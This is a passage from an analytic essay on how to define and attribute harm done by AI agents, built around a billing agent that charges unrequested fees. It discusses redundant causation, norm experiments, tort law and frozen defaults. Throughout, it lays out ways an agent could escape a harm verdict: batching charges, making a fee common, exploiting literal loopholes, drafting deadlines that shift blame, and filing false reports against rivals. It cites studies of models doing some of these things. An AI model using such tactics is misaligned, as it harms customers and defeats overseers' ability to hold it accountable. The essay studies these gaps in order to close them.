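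Halpern and Hitchcock add the normality ordering to this older definition. The account stays in credit only in a world with neither fee, so that world is the only witness for either fee. If both fees are abnormal, the witness is more normal than the actual world, and both fees count as causes. They rank equally, because causes rank by their best witnesses and these two share one. The ordering made Bob's act the stronger cause when he maliciously threw his cigarette into Anne's gasoline, but it couldn't do the same for the rival's fee, even if that fee was outright fraud and the agent's was a careless mistake.

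The verdict changes if the other charge is routine, like the insurance premium. Collecting the premium is typical, while charging an unrequested fee is atypical. The witness must still lack both charges, so it is more normal than the actual world in lacking the fee but less normal in lacking the premium. By Halpern and Hitchcock's guidelines, the two worlds are incomparable, so the witness doesn't count and the agent's fee is no longer a cause of the overdraft. The premium has the same witness, so it isn't a cause either, and the overdraft has no cause in the model.

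The antidote story has the same structure. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that, on their account, neither the antidote nor the assassin's decision not to use poison is a cause of the victim's survival, and they don't find this especially counterintuitive. The result is easy to accept there because people seldom look for the cause of a normal outcome. But an overdraft is a loss, and the customer will want someone to explain it.

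Their guidelines allow an exception if special considerations settle how two worlds compare. A modeler could decide that removing an unrequested fee matters more than keeping a routine premium. The witness would then be more normal than the actual world, and the agent's fee would again be a cause, but so would the premium. In this model, any ordering that makes the fee a cause also makes the premium one.

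There is a reasonable case for clearing the agent here. The customer owed the premium and didn't have the money for it, so canceling the fee would not have prevented the overdraft. But an agent that can see balances and payment dates could exploit this excuse by charging only accounts that a routine payment is about to overdraw anyway.

A routine charge can also be wrongful. If the rival's unrequested fee now appears on most accounts, it counts as typical by a statistical standard and excuses the agent just as the premium does. A company that makes its fee common can therefore provide an excuse for another company whose fee is still rare.

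### When one cause comes first

The escape usually fails in cases of preemption, where one cause produces the outcome and so stops a backup from producing it. Suppose the bank handles charges one at a time and rejects any charge to an overdrawn account. The agent's fee arrives first and overdraws the account, so the bank rejects the rival's fee. Without the agent's fee, the bank would have accepted the rival's, and the account would have been overdrawn anyway. The agent's fee is therefore not a but-for cause, even though it produced the overdraft.

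The agent's fee is still an actual cause. Let T be 1 if the bank accepts the rival's fee, so that T = R × (1 − A) and O = max(A, T). T is actually 0, and if we hold it there and remove the agent's fee, the account stays in credit. With a default utility of 1, the agent's fee causes a harm of 0.4. It is also a strict harm, because the rival's fee would also have left the customer with a utility of 0.6, no worse than what happened.

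For the same reason, Beckers and colleagues count Batman's heart attack as a harm, although the cannonball would have killed him anyway.

Beckers and colleagues give a similar example with an autonomous weapon. A military drone must decide whether to bomb a camp that may belong to rebels or to refugees. The rebels are about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. The refugees would have died either way, but Beckers and colleagues think the drone intuitively harmed them, and their treatment of preemption supports that verdict.

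The same method can also identify too many causes. In another of their examples, an officer decides whether to order two soldiers to shoot someone. One soldier is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer orders, so one of them will kill the victim either way. If the officer gives the order, the officer seems to have caused the death. That seems much less plausible if the officer withholds the order and the spy shoots, but under the definition the officer caused the death in both cases. Beckers and colleagues note that one could appeal to a normative difference between giving the order and withholding it, but they leave the problem aside because it isn't specific to harm.

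When worlds are ranked by normality, the verdict in preemption cases again depends on the backup. If one assassin poisons a drink and a second was ready to do it if the first didn't, the witness is a world in which neither does. Poisoning is atypical, so this world is more normal than the actual one, and the first assassin is still a cause of the death. Likewise, the agent is still a cause when the backup is a rival's unrequested fee.

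Suppose the backup cause is a routine insurance premium. The fee arrives in the morning, and the bank then rejects the premium in the evening. The witness must be a world with no fee in which the premium doesn't overdraw the account either. In that world, either the bank fails to collect a premium that is due or no premium is due, and both are atypical. The witness is therefore incomparable with the actual world, so the agent doesn't count as a cause under the ordering.

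| What happened | Agent's fee under Beckers and colleagues' definition | Agent's fee under Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering |
|---|---|---|
| The bank collects the agent's fee and a rival's unrequested fee together | No harm | A cause, equal in rank to the rival's fee |
| The bank collects the agent's fee and a routine premium together | No harm | Not a cause |
| The agent's fee comes first and the bank rejects the rival's fee | Harm of 0.4 | A cause |
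| The agent's fee comes first and the bank rejects the premium | Harm of 0.4 | Not a cause |

Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the same fee is therefore a harm of 0.4 if the bank collects charges one by one and no harm if it collects them in a batch. An agent that can choose when to submit its charges could time them to be collected in a batch.

Whether an event counts as a cause can also depend on how detailed the model is, and the records limit that detail. Batman's heart attack counts as a cause only because the model has separate variables for what stopped his heart and whether the cannonball killed him. With variables only for the heart attack, the cannonball and the death, his case would look just like that of the two fees, and neither event alone would be a cause. If an agent's logs give the date of each charge but not the time, nobody can build the more detailed model, and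 a fee that preempted another could look like one of two simultaneous fees.

### How people judge redundant causes

People's judgments about redundant causes do not match either definition. For instance, supersession disappears when either factor alone is enough. Kominsky and colleagues tested a version of the motion-detector story in which one person was enough to set off the detector. Participants rated Suzy's causal role at 4.62 out of 7 when the boss had asked Billy to come and at 4.53 when the boss had told him to stay away, a difference that was not statistically significant.

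Icard and colleagues asked how people judge the other person, whose own behavior was either normal or abnormal. When either factor alone is enough, the measure of causal strength from the previous section equals the probability that people imagine the factor as present. An abnormal factor, which people are less likely to imagine, should therefore seem like less of a cause than a normal one. Icard and colleagues call this surprising prediction abnormal deflation.

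They tested this in two experiments. In the first, Billy either followed a rule or broke one, such as by ignoring a signal or stealing from a friend. The outcomes ranged from a car starting to a bridge collapsing. The second experiment replaced rule-breaking with improbable events. Each experiment used four stories, and each participant read one version of one story, in which the outcome required either both factors or just one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the factor had caused the outcome.

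| Factor rated | Participants analyzed | Both factors needed: normal | Both factors needed: abnormal | Either factor enough: normal | Either factor enough: abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An act that followed or broke a rule | 426 | 3.37 | 5.61 | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| A probable or improbable event | 370 | 4.58 | 5.58 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

Breaking a rule raised the rating by 2.24 points when both acts were needed but lowered it by 0.93 when either was enough. The size of the drop didn't differ significantly between stories in either experiment.

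A wish to blame wrongdoers doesn't easily explain this, since the person who behaved worse got the lower rating. But the drops are modest, and in the second experiment Icard and colleagues excluded 110 of the 480 recruits for wrong answers to comprehension questions. The ratings also concern only causation, so participants may still have thought that the rule-breaker deserved more blame.

A routine act therefore helps excuse an AI agent when the damage also depends on someone else's wrongdoing, but has the opposite effect when the agent's own act would have been enough. In the earlier example, where the damage also needed another party's serious wrong, the AI's step had a causal strength of 0.19 if it was routine and 0.91 if it was abnormal. If either act is enough, the figures are 0.9 for a routine step and 0.1 for an abnormal one.

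This also puts two of the escape routes in conflict. An agent can lower a statistical default by making its fee common, but the more normal the fee becomes, the more people should see it as a cause of overdrafts that another charge would have produced anyway. The agent would benefit from both effects only if people thought of the fee as normal when setting the default and abnormal when judging causes.

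The ordering matches only some of these findings. It gives two abnormal fees the same rank, which fits the result that Billy's misconduct doesn't lower Suzy's rating. It doesn't predict abnormal deflation, because two causes that share their only witness can't differ in rank. When one charge is abnormal and the other routine, the ordering clears both, but people would probably see the routine charge as the stronger cause.

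### Judging the set of acts

One reply is to judge the acts together. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit gives a case in which two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter individually makes the victim worse off, since the victim would have died from the other shot anyway, but together they do. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The set includes only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders.

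This is close to the joint cause in Halpern's definition, where AC3 similarly removes unnecessary members. In the case of the two fees, both approaches pick out the agent and the rival, and Parfit's principle adds that each may have acted wrongly.

But Parfit's principle is about wrongness, and it leaves the harm of each act at zero. It would not affect an AI system that minimizes measured harm unless the designer also assigned the system some of the harm done by the set. If each company is assigned the full 0.4, the total is 0.8, twice the customer's loss. That may be acceptable for a deterrent but not for an estimate of damage. If the companies split the 0.4 equally, an agent can reduce its share by acting alongside others whose acts would also be enough. With ten fees that are each enough, the share for each fee is 0.04.

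The principle is also less convincing for agents that act independently. If the agent did not know that the rival would charge the same account, the two fees form a set only by coincidence. But the agent can still expect its own fee to do harm. If it thinks there is a 5% chance of a second fee, the expected harm of its own is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, even though the fee may later be judged to have done none. The gap is most serious when agents expect one another to charge, and the idea of a joint wrong fits those cases well.

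Responsibility is harder to assign when each contribution is very small. Suppose an account holds $20 and 100 agents each take 50 cents, for a total of $50. No single charge affects whether the account is overdrawn. At least 60 agents would have to refrain to prevent the overdraft, so any 60 of them form a smallest group that could have prevented it. There are an enormous number of these groups, each agent belongs to many of them, and the choice of which group to hold responsible is arbitrary.

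Parfit discusses a similar case, in which each of a thousand torturers presses a button that makes a thousand victims' pain imperceptibly worse. Together, they leave the victims in severe pain. Parfit thinks each torturer acts wrongly, but his principle for such cases applies only if each member of the group knows the facts and believes that enough others will act. An agent that knows only about its own 50-cent charge would not meet that condition.

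A designer could instead give each agent a numerical share of responsibility. In *Responsibility and blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) set a voter's degree of responsibility for an 11–0 result at 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that vote became decisive. For a 1001–0 result, it is 1/501. By the same method, each of the 100 agents has a share of 1/60. If 200 agents took 50 cents each, the share would fall to 1/160. A penalty proportional to this share would weaken as more agents joined in.

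### The legal rule

Courts faced the same problem long ago in cases about fires. In Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway (1920), a railroad's engine started a fire that merged with another before reaching the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota court held that the railroad could be liable if its fire was a material element in the destruction, even if the other fire might have done the same damage.

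The third *Restatement of Torts* makes this a general rule. If each of several acts alone would have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. Both companies therefore count as factual causes in the overdraft case.

The *Restatement* rule also deals better with the routine premium, because it applies whether or not the other cause was wrongful. The premium would therefore not excuse the agent's fee. The premium would be a factual cause too, but the insurer would not be liable, because it did nothing wrong. American courts have not always agreed about innocent causes. In Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway (1927), the Wisconsin court held a railroad liable for one of two merging fires but suggested that the result could differ if the other fire had a natural origin.

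The law can use a broad rule about causes because fault is judged separately. Beckers and colleagues' morally neutral definition of harm has no separate test for fault, so if the legal rule were added to it, the insurer would count as harming the customer just as much as the agent did.

The rule has limits even in court. The *Restatement*'s version covers physical harm, so a court would have to extend it to a financial loss such as an overdraft. The customer would also need records showing that each charge alone was enough to overdraw the account. The rule offers little protection against tiny contributions like the 50-cent charges, none of which would have overdrawn the account alone. Under the *Restatement*, such a charge can count as part of a larger set that was enough, but there is no liability for negligent conduct that made only a trivial contribution to the set. A hundred agents could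 therefore overdraw an account together while each contributed too little for a court to hold it liable.

### Copies of one model as one agent

If the agent and the rival's system are copies of the same model, one could treat them as a single agent. The joint cause is then that agent's own act. Beckers and colleagues' definition already allows a combination of events to be a cause, so it needs no change. The single agent charged both fees when it could have charged neither, and it caused a harm of 0.4. Treating the copies as one agent also covers contributions that are too small to matter separately, because the 50-cent charges become one charge of $50.

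It is unclear when copies of a model should count as one agent, since two companies may give the same model different instructions or train it further for their own purposes. A more modest approach is to include the AI model's disposition as a variable in the causal model. Let M be 1 if the AI model tends to add unrequested fees when told to raise revenue, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that both companies' systems charge the fee only because of this tendency. If M had been 0, neither would have charged it, and the account would have stayed in credit. The disposition is then a but-for cause of the overdraft, and we can trace the harm to the developer's training choices without deciding whether the copies are one agent.

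This moves the verdict of harm from the companies to the developer. Each company told its system to raise revenue, but changing one company's instruction would not have prevented the overdraft, because the other company's system would still have charged the customer, so neither instruction is a cause on its own. A company could avoid blame by pointing to a competitor that uses the same model, unless the law or its contract with the customer makes it responsible for the fee its own system charged.

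Grouping copies doesn't help at all if the other charge comes from a different model, a person or a routine payment. It would help only partly with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, where about 95% of the roughly 700 agents were copies of one research model. Grouping would turn most of the attack into a single act but leave out about 35 agents. If the copies alone did enough to cause the damage, each of those agents could still point out that its own part made no difference.

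Companies could also use several models to avoid being grouped. Grouping agents by operator would catch a single company that spreads its charges over many systems, but not a hundred separate companies, each with its own model, that each take 50 cents from the same account.

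## Do moral and legal rules hold when practice shifts?

A prescriptive default depends on what a rule requires, so it does not fall just because more agents break the rule. If companies may charge customers only for what they request, the default utility in the fee example is 1, and an unrequested fee causes a harm of 0.4 whether 5% or 95% of accounts are charged.

An agent could still escape the verdict if, as the fee spread, it changed the rule, how people interpret it, or their willingness to apply it.

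### Rules and frequency in experiments

The best-known test uses a story by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008). A receptionist keeps a supply of pens. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, despite repeated reminders. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen for an important message. Participants rated their agreement that each person had caused the problem on a scale from −3 to 3, and the average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. They named the professor as the cause even though professors regularly took pens.

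In Roxborough and Cumby's (2009) version of Knobe and Fraser's study, only the professors habitually took pens. They expected participants to see the assistant's unusual act as more of a cause, but the assistant's rating did not change significantly. In an unplanned comparison, they found that the professor's rating differed from the one in the original study, and they took this as evidence that frequency matters too. Sytsma and colleagues were unconvinced because the comparison involved students in two countries and one of the studies had only 18 participants.

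In their own experiments with the pen story, a person's habits affected causal ratings but a group's habits did not. This was true with or without the rule, and again in their largest study, of 760 participants. In one case, personal habits outweighed the rule. When Professor Smith broke the rule but seldom took pens, and the assistant habitually took them with permission, participants rated the assistant as more of a cause.

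The same researchers found an even clearer effect of rules in *Following the FAD* (Livengood, Sytsma and Rose, 2017). They had 72 people read about a computer that crashes if two people log in at once. In the story, Lauren and Jane both logged in, although company policy prohibited Jane from doing so. On a scale from 1 to 7, Lauren's causal rating was 2.42 and Jane's was 5.21. When the story mentioned no policy, both ratings were 2.70. The rule therefore raised Jane's rating and made little difference to Lauren's.

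In the final study, Lauren was alone and any login would crash the computer. The 269 participants rated Lauren's causal role before and after reading about the policy. Some also learned how often Lauren or other employees logged in.

| What participants learned about logins | Lauren's rating before the rule | Lauren's rating after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.70 | 5.56 |
| Lauren typically logs in | 2.36 | 5.92 |
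| Lauren typically doesn't | 2.93 | 5.72 |
| Other employees typically log in | 2.89 | 6.02 |
| Other employees typically don't | 2.96 | 5.82 |

The rule raised the ratings by about three points, while frequency made little difference. Without a rule, people tended to deny that Lauren had caused the crash, even though her login was enough to crash the system. This was partly due to the wording. When Livengood and colleagues asked a separate group whether the system crashed "because Lauren logged in", the average rating was 4.03.

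One proposal is to remove statistical norms from Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering and treat whatever the rules allow people to do as normal. This would prevent a fee from becoming normal just by becoming common. It would also protect any agent that stays within the rules.

But frequency matters in some circumstances. In *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, Kirfel and Lagnado (2018) showed people videos in which Tom and Ben park in a town's two central spaces on a Friday and block a delivery truck. Tom has parked there all week, while Ben has either done the same or come only on Friday. No rule forbids parking. Participants rated Ben's causal role at 6.07 out of 10 and Tom's at 4.86 when Ben had come only on Friday, a sign had warned the drivers about the truck, and the truck needed just one space, so that both cars were necessary to block it. If the drivers knew nothing about the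 truck, frequency made no difference.

When either car was enough to block the truck, the frequent parker was rated slightly higher (6.66 against 6.16). In a second experiment (735 people in the final sample), the truck might come on any day, and the effect of frequency disappeared.

People saw Tom as less of a cause because of his habit, but they saw the habitual pen-taker as more of one. A likely reason is that Tom's parking was harmless on days when no truck came, while every pen taken brought the shortage closer. An agent that has charged unrequested fees for years resembles the pen-taker. These studies offer little evidence that people would excuse it because other companies charge such fees too, and its own record could count against it.

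### What people mean by "cause"

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose explain their results with what they call the responsibility view. On this view, when people say that someone caused a bad outcome, they mean something close to "that person is responsible for it". If everybody was doing something, that may explain why a person did it, but people don't usually treat it as an excuse. They do consider a person's own bad habits when judging responsibility, as with the habitual jaywalker.

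If this view is right, the experiments are good evidence of whom people would hold responsible when an AI system breaks a rule, but weaker evidence that a definition of harm should contain a normality ordering. Beckers and colleagues want a morally neutral notion of harm, so they would have little reason to copy judgments that are really about responsibility.

A rival explanation, the bias view, is that people want to blame whoever broke a rule and exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, describe a rollerblader who hits a pedestrian after a cat startles the pedestrian into stepping aside. Most people say the cat caused the collision, but if a rule prohibits rollerblading on the path, most say the rollerblader did.

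To distinguish the two views, Güver and Kneer ran five experiments with 2,688 participants, using rules with no bearing on the injury. One rule required rollerbladers to wear helmets, which is sensible but doesn't protect pedestrians. Another banned skating in a grey shirt, which has no apparent purpose. Participants still rated people who broke such rules as more of a cause of the injury. Differences in what the person knew, wanted or should have foreseen did not explain the effect. They conclude that the effect is a bias, since breaking a pointless rule shouldn't make anyone more responsible for an injury.

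An AI could exploit prescriptive defaults even if changes in common practice don't shift them. Suppose a company requires customers to confirm every invoice by noon and charges one who misses the deadline a fee for something they didn't request. People may then see the customer as a cause of the loss, although the company chose both the fee and the deadline. An AI agent that drafts such terms could shift causal responsibility to customers without making its fees more common.

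### Custom in court

Courts have also refused to treat common practice as the final standard. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a US federal appeals court held two tugs liable for losing their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews to seek shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Hardly any tug companies supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice usually matches reasonable care but never defines it, because a whole calling "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

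By the same reasoning, a company could not defend an unsafe AI agent just by showing that its competitors' agents were equally unsafe. Custom has traditionally counted for more in medicine, where a doctor who follows the profession's usual practice is generally not negligent. But in Helling v. Carey (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held two ophthalmologists liable for not giving a patient in her early thirties a simple glaucoma test, even though the profession did not routinely test people under 40.

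Hand's approach works because a judge can decide after an accident that an entire industry was careless. But an AI system that minimizes measured harm needs its default before it acts. If its designer copies the industry's current practice, the system has a statistical default until a court objects.

### When common conduct starts to look right

A moral rule holds back a spreading practice only while people still accept the rule. Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, found that people regard an act as more moral if it is common. Participants watched others play a game in which each player could keep money or invest it for the group's benefit, and judged the players' choices after each round. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017), they rated selfish choices as more moral and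 less deserving of a penalty when most players made them. Commonness also affected how willing participants were to pay to punish selfishness. They still considered generous choices better than selfish ones.

Later experiments measured people's own moral views separately from their beliefs about what others think. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 participants in total. Participants judged various acts, were told that either 20% or 80% of people did them, and then judged them again. The table gives the average changes for acts that people viewed negatively, in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary.

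| Belief | Change after learning that 80% do it | Change after learning that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| How far others approve of it | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral others think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral I think it is | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely I am to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

People who learned that an act was common thought others approved of it much more, but hardly changed their own moral view. How common an act was affected their own view more when the act concerned fairness or social conventions than when it concerned harm. Their moral ratings of harmful acts fell slightly even after they learned that the acts were common.

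This is reassuring for a rule against injuring people, but less so for a rule against unrequested fees, which many people might see as a matter of fairness or business custom. The way a designer learns the moral rule also matters. If the designer asks people what society accepts, a practice can lower the default by becoming common, even if nobody's own opinion has changed. Deutchman and colleagues found that commonness affected people's beliefs about others' moral views roughly as much for harmful acts as for unfair ones. Asking people what they themselves think is wrong would give a more stable answer.

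People may also confuse moral norms with statistical ones. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found that people strongly associate "common" with "moral", infer each from the other, and mix them up when recalling what they have read. An AI system that learns moral rules from people's answers could therefore pick up statistical norms as well.

Surveys show the same association outside the laboratory. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a correlation of 0.84 between how common and how appropriate people consider 150 everyday behaviors. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* reports that, among more than 35,000 people in 31 European countries, those who thought a questionable act such as cheating on taxes was more frequent also tended to find it more justified. These correlations don't show how much practice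 changes opinion, because people also do more of what they consider acceptable.

Moral norms may respond to arguments as well as to how common a practice is. *Global directions of change in moral norms* tests the moral argument theory, which holds that the arguments for and against a position help to explain which way opinion moves. Over the past half-century, opinion on 27 moral issues changed in almost the same pattern in the United States and Britain. For example, acceptance of homosexuality rose quickly, while acceptance of the death penalty fell. If arguments matter this much, a harmful fee might stay unpopular even after it becomes common, because the case against it is just as strong. But an AI system could influence opinion both by spreading the fee and by arguing for it.

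### Rules that refer to practice

Some rules refer to what others do. Custom is still evidence of reasonable care after The T.J. Hooper, for example. Suppose a court or designer gives usual practice a weight w, between 0 and 1, and gives the rule against unrequested fees a weight of 1 − w. If p is again the share of accounts that carry the fee, the default utility is 1 − 0.4wp, and the harm per charged account is 0.4(1 − wp).

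With 90% of accounts charged, the measured harm is 0.40 if practice has no weight (w = 0), 0.31 if w is 0.25, 0.22 if w is 0.5, and 0.04 if practice alone decides (w = 1). Courts don't calculate care this way, but the formula gives a sense of how far measured harm can fall when the default is only partly prescriptive.

The phrase "state of the art" can mean either the best available knowledge or what an industry generally does. Under European product liability law, a producer can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1997 the European Court of Justice interpreted "knowledge" here as the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the industry's usual practice, so a company could not lower the standard by persuading its competitors to be careless. The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems instead refer to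 the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. That wording makes it easier to argue from common practice, though the practice experts acknowledge as good may still be stricter than what companies do.

Some AI developers' safety policies have allowed them to change their safeguards in response to what rivals do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 also allowed weaker safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent measures. Both companies have revised these documents repeatedly.

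The reasoning behind these clauses resembles the defense of the two companies that each overdrew the same account. If a rival has already created the danger, one more system without strong safeguards may add little to it. This can be true, and a developer that keeps costly safeguards might lose business without making anyone safer. But the least careful developer then affects what the others are allowed to do. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system without adequate protection, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the rival prevents it from using the clause to undercut that rival, but it could still weaken its safeguards a great deal.

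### Obeying the letter of a rule

An agent can also follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Suppose the billing agent may charge only for things that customers have requested. It adds a pre-ticked box to the sign-up form, and customers who overlook the box have now "requested" a service that is worthless to them. Their utility is still 0.6, but if the default is whatever the literal rule permits, the measured harm is zero. A 2011 European Union directive lets consumers recover extra payments obtained through pre-ticked boxes, but the agent could use a confusing button instead.

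Language models can find such gaps by themselves. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal and then an ambiguous user instruction that conflicted with it. Proprietary models and the stronger open ones could exploit the ambiguity to pursue their original goal. Those that did reasoned explicitly about the ambiguity and the conflict, so they had not simply misunderstood the user.

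More precise wording only partly solves the problem. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments on delegated cheating, prohibitions had to be highly specific to work well. But a specific prohibition covers fewer cases, which leaves an agent more ways around it. A broader rule, such as one against charges that a reasonable customer would not expect, covers both the ticked box and the confusing button. But such a rule again depends on common practice, because customers come to expect whatever most companies do.

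### Why "do not cause harm" cannot set the default

The broadest rule, that an agent must not cause harm, cannot set the default in a definition of harm, even though it seems to avoid loopholes. One needs the definition to know which acts the rule forbids, and the fee example shows the problem this creates.

Suppose the default action must do no harm, and the agent can either add the fee or leave the account alone. If the default is to leave the account alone, adding the fee does a harm of 0.4 and leaving it alone does none, so this default satisfies the rule. If the default is to add the fee, the customer's utility under the default is 0.6, so adding the fee does a harm of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and this default satisfies the rule too. Leaving the account alone also does no harm under this second default.

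A default utility has the same problem. Let the default d be the lowest utility that a customer can end up with if the agent does only harmless things. If d is 1, the fee is harmful, so the agent may not charge it and the customer ends up at 1, as assumed. If d is 0.6, the fee is harmless, so the agent may charge it and the customer can end up at 0.6, as assumed. No value in between is consistent. If d is 0.8, the fee causes a harm of 0.2, so the agent may not charge it and the customer ends up at 1 instead of 0.8. The rule therefore allows exactly two defaults, 1 and 0.6, and gives no basis for choosing between them.

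An agent that wants to charge the fee could adopt the lenient default without contradicting itself. If its designer uses current practice to choose between the defaults, the chosen default is statistical again.

A designer can avoid the circularity by setting the default with a rule that does not mention harm, such as one about what customers have agreed to pay for. The utilities then determine how much harm the fee did. But we can't use the verdict to explain why the fee was wrong, because the verdict already assumes that the fee broke a rule. Mistakes in the rule also carry over to the verdict. For example, if a law permits a damaging fee and the default follows the law, the measured harm is zero.

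### Who writes and enforces the rules

An agent might try to change the rule itself. Rule-makers often consult the public, and public support is easy to fake. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules requiring equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had submitted more than seven million using automated software, without needing advanced AI. The fake comments may not have affected the decision. An AI system could also influence rules less visibly, for instance by drafting the industry standard that a regulator later adopts.

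Even if the rule stays the same, agents can interfere with its enforcement. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three competitive settings in which language models marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbot services, or fished in a shared lake. The agents were subject to written rules based on real ones, such as Meta's advertising policies, and could report each other for violations. In the simplest system, any report got the accused agent removed immediately.

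Half the agents in each population were "bad". Some of these were told to win at all costs. Others were told to follow the rules but came from a model trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. This second group broke the rules considerably more often than the good agents. In the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports, although nobody had trained them to, and some explicitly reasoned that reports could eliminate competitors. Good agents were eliminated nearly as quickly as bad ones.

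In the fishing setting, the bad agents that had learned from harmful data mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest they did so because overfishing by others reduced everyone's future catch, so an honest report served the agent's own interests. Bad agents instructed to win at all costs filed far more false reports there.

A better system kept a record of each agent's reliability and imposed growing penalties for repeated false reports. The best version removed good agents at half the rate of the simplest system while catching the same share of bad ones, though no version was best in every setting.

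These experiments measured rule-breaking under fixed rules. Similar behavior could distort judgments of harm under a prescriptive default, because someone has to determine who broke the rule. An agent whose act did damage only in combination with a competitor's act would benefit especially from a false report about the competitor. If people believed the report, the competitor's apparent misconduct would make the agent look like less of a cause.

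### The three escape routes under a rule

If a clear rule forbids unrequested fees, an agent can't take the first route and excuse the fee by making it common. This holds as long as the rule doesn't depend on common practice and the agent can't change how people interpret or enforce it.

The second route, which relies on someone else's wrongdoing, depends on how the rule treats the agent's own step. Suppose a company may share payment details with a contractor but does not have to. If the ordering considers only rules, sharing and not sharing are equally normal. The world in which the agent keeps the details to itself is therefore a valid witness, and sharing them is a cause of the customer's loss. Under Livengood and colleagues' proposal, a permitted act is normal and its absence is less so, so the agent is cleared again. This proposal fits people's judgments of Lauren better, but it also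 protects an agent that uses a permitted step to exploit a contractor's fraud. The law on intervening acts would remove that protection if it treated sharing details with a contractor likely to commit fraud as negligent.

The same choice affects the third route, in which each of several causes is enough on its own. The table applies Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering to the earlier examples, using three ways to decide what is normal. Its results depend on the assumptions that unrequested fees break a rule and that the insurer may waive its premium.

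| Agent's act | Normal means usual | Normal means within the rules | Permitted acts are more normal than their absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges a fee that most accounts carry | Not a cause | A cause | A cause |
| Shares details with a contractor who commits fraud | Not a cause | A cause | Not a cause |
| Charges a rare fee together with a rival's common one | Not a cause | A cause | A cause |
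| Charges a rare fee together with a routine premium | Not a cause | A cause | Not a cause |

Under an ordering based only on rules, the agent is a cause of the overdraft in every row, but the insurer's premium is also a cause. If the insurer had a duty to collect the premium, the world without either charge would be better in one respect and worse in another, so the agent would no longer count as a cause.

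Beckers and colleagues' definition uses no ordering, and a prescriptive default doesn't help it with the two fees. Neither fee meets the causal condition in H2, so the definition still assigns both companies zero harm for the overdraft, even under a rule that both broke.

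## Would a default that the AI cannot change hold?

A rule against unrequested fees helps only while people agree on what it means and enforce it, and many kinds of damage have no clear rule. A designer could instead try to set a default that the AI cannot change. The default could be whatever was normal on a fixed date, or whatever would be normal if the AI had never acted. It could also follow norms as they change but ignore the changes that the AI caused.

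### Freezing the default

Suppose a designer fixes the default utility at 1 in January and tolerates shortfalls of up to 0.05. If the agent then lowers utility by 0.05 a month, the first cut falls within the tolerance, but each of the next seven adds 0.05 of harm. The total is 0.35, the same as for a single cut of 0.4. With a default that followed practice, the eight cuts counted as no harm. Persuading other companies to charge the fee doesn't help the agent either.

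A fixed default becomes outdated as norms change. Suppose customers normally got a free paper bill in January, which accounts for 0.1 of their utility. Ten years later, every company bills electronically and nobody expects paper, though some customers would still like it. If an agent could mail such a customer a paper bill but doesn't, the customer's utility is 0.9 instead of the default 1, so the agent counts as causing a harm of 0.1. Most people would call this a failure to benefit the customer, like Batman's decision to keep the golf clubs.

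A fixed default can also become too lenient. If new software lets companies find and refund duplicate charges, customers might come to expect a utility of 1.1. An agent that leaves the software switched off keeps its customers at the fixed default of 1, so it does no measured harm. Similarly, a standard frozen before radio weather reports existed would have excused the tug owners in The T.J. Hooper.

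Some situations will have no precedent at the chosen date. For example, customers might start using their own AI agents to query their bills, and the company's agent might charge for each query. Nobody sent or paid for such queries in January, so someone has to decide whether the charge is more like the unrequested fee or an ordinary price for extra service. If the company's agent can influence that decision, it can influence the default again.

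If the agent knows in advance when the default will be fixed, it has a reason to act before then. Suppose the default will be whatever outcome is most common on January 1. If the agent gets the fee onto 60% of accounts by then, the default is permanently 0.6, and the fee never counts as harm, even if every other company later drops it. If the default is the average outcome instead, it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76, so each fee counts as a harm of 0.16 instead of 0.4. A moving default would recover when the practice declined. The designer could choose a past date, before anyone knew it would matter, but then the default would be older from the start.

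### Standards that an AI can influence

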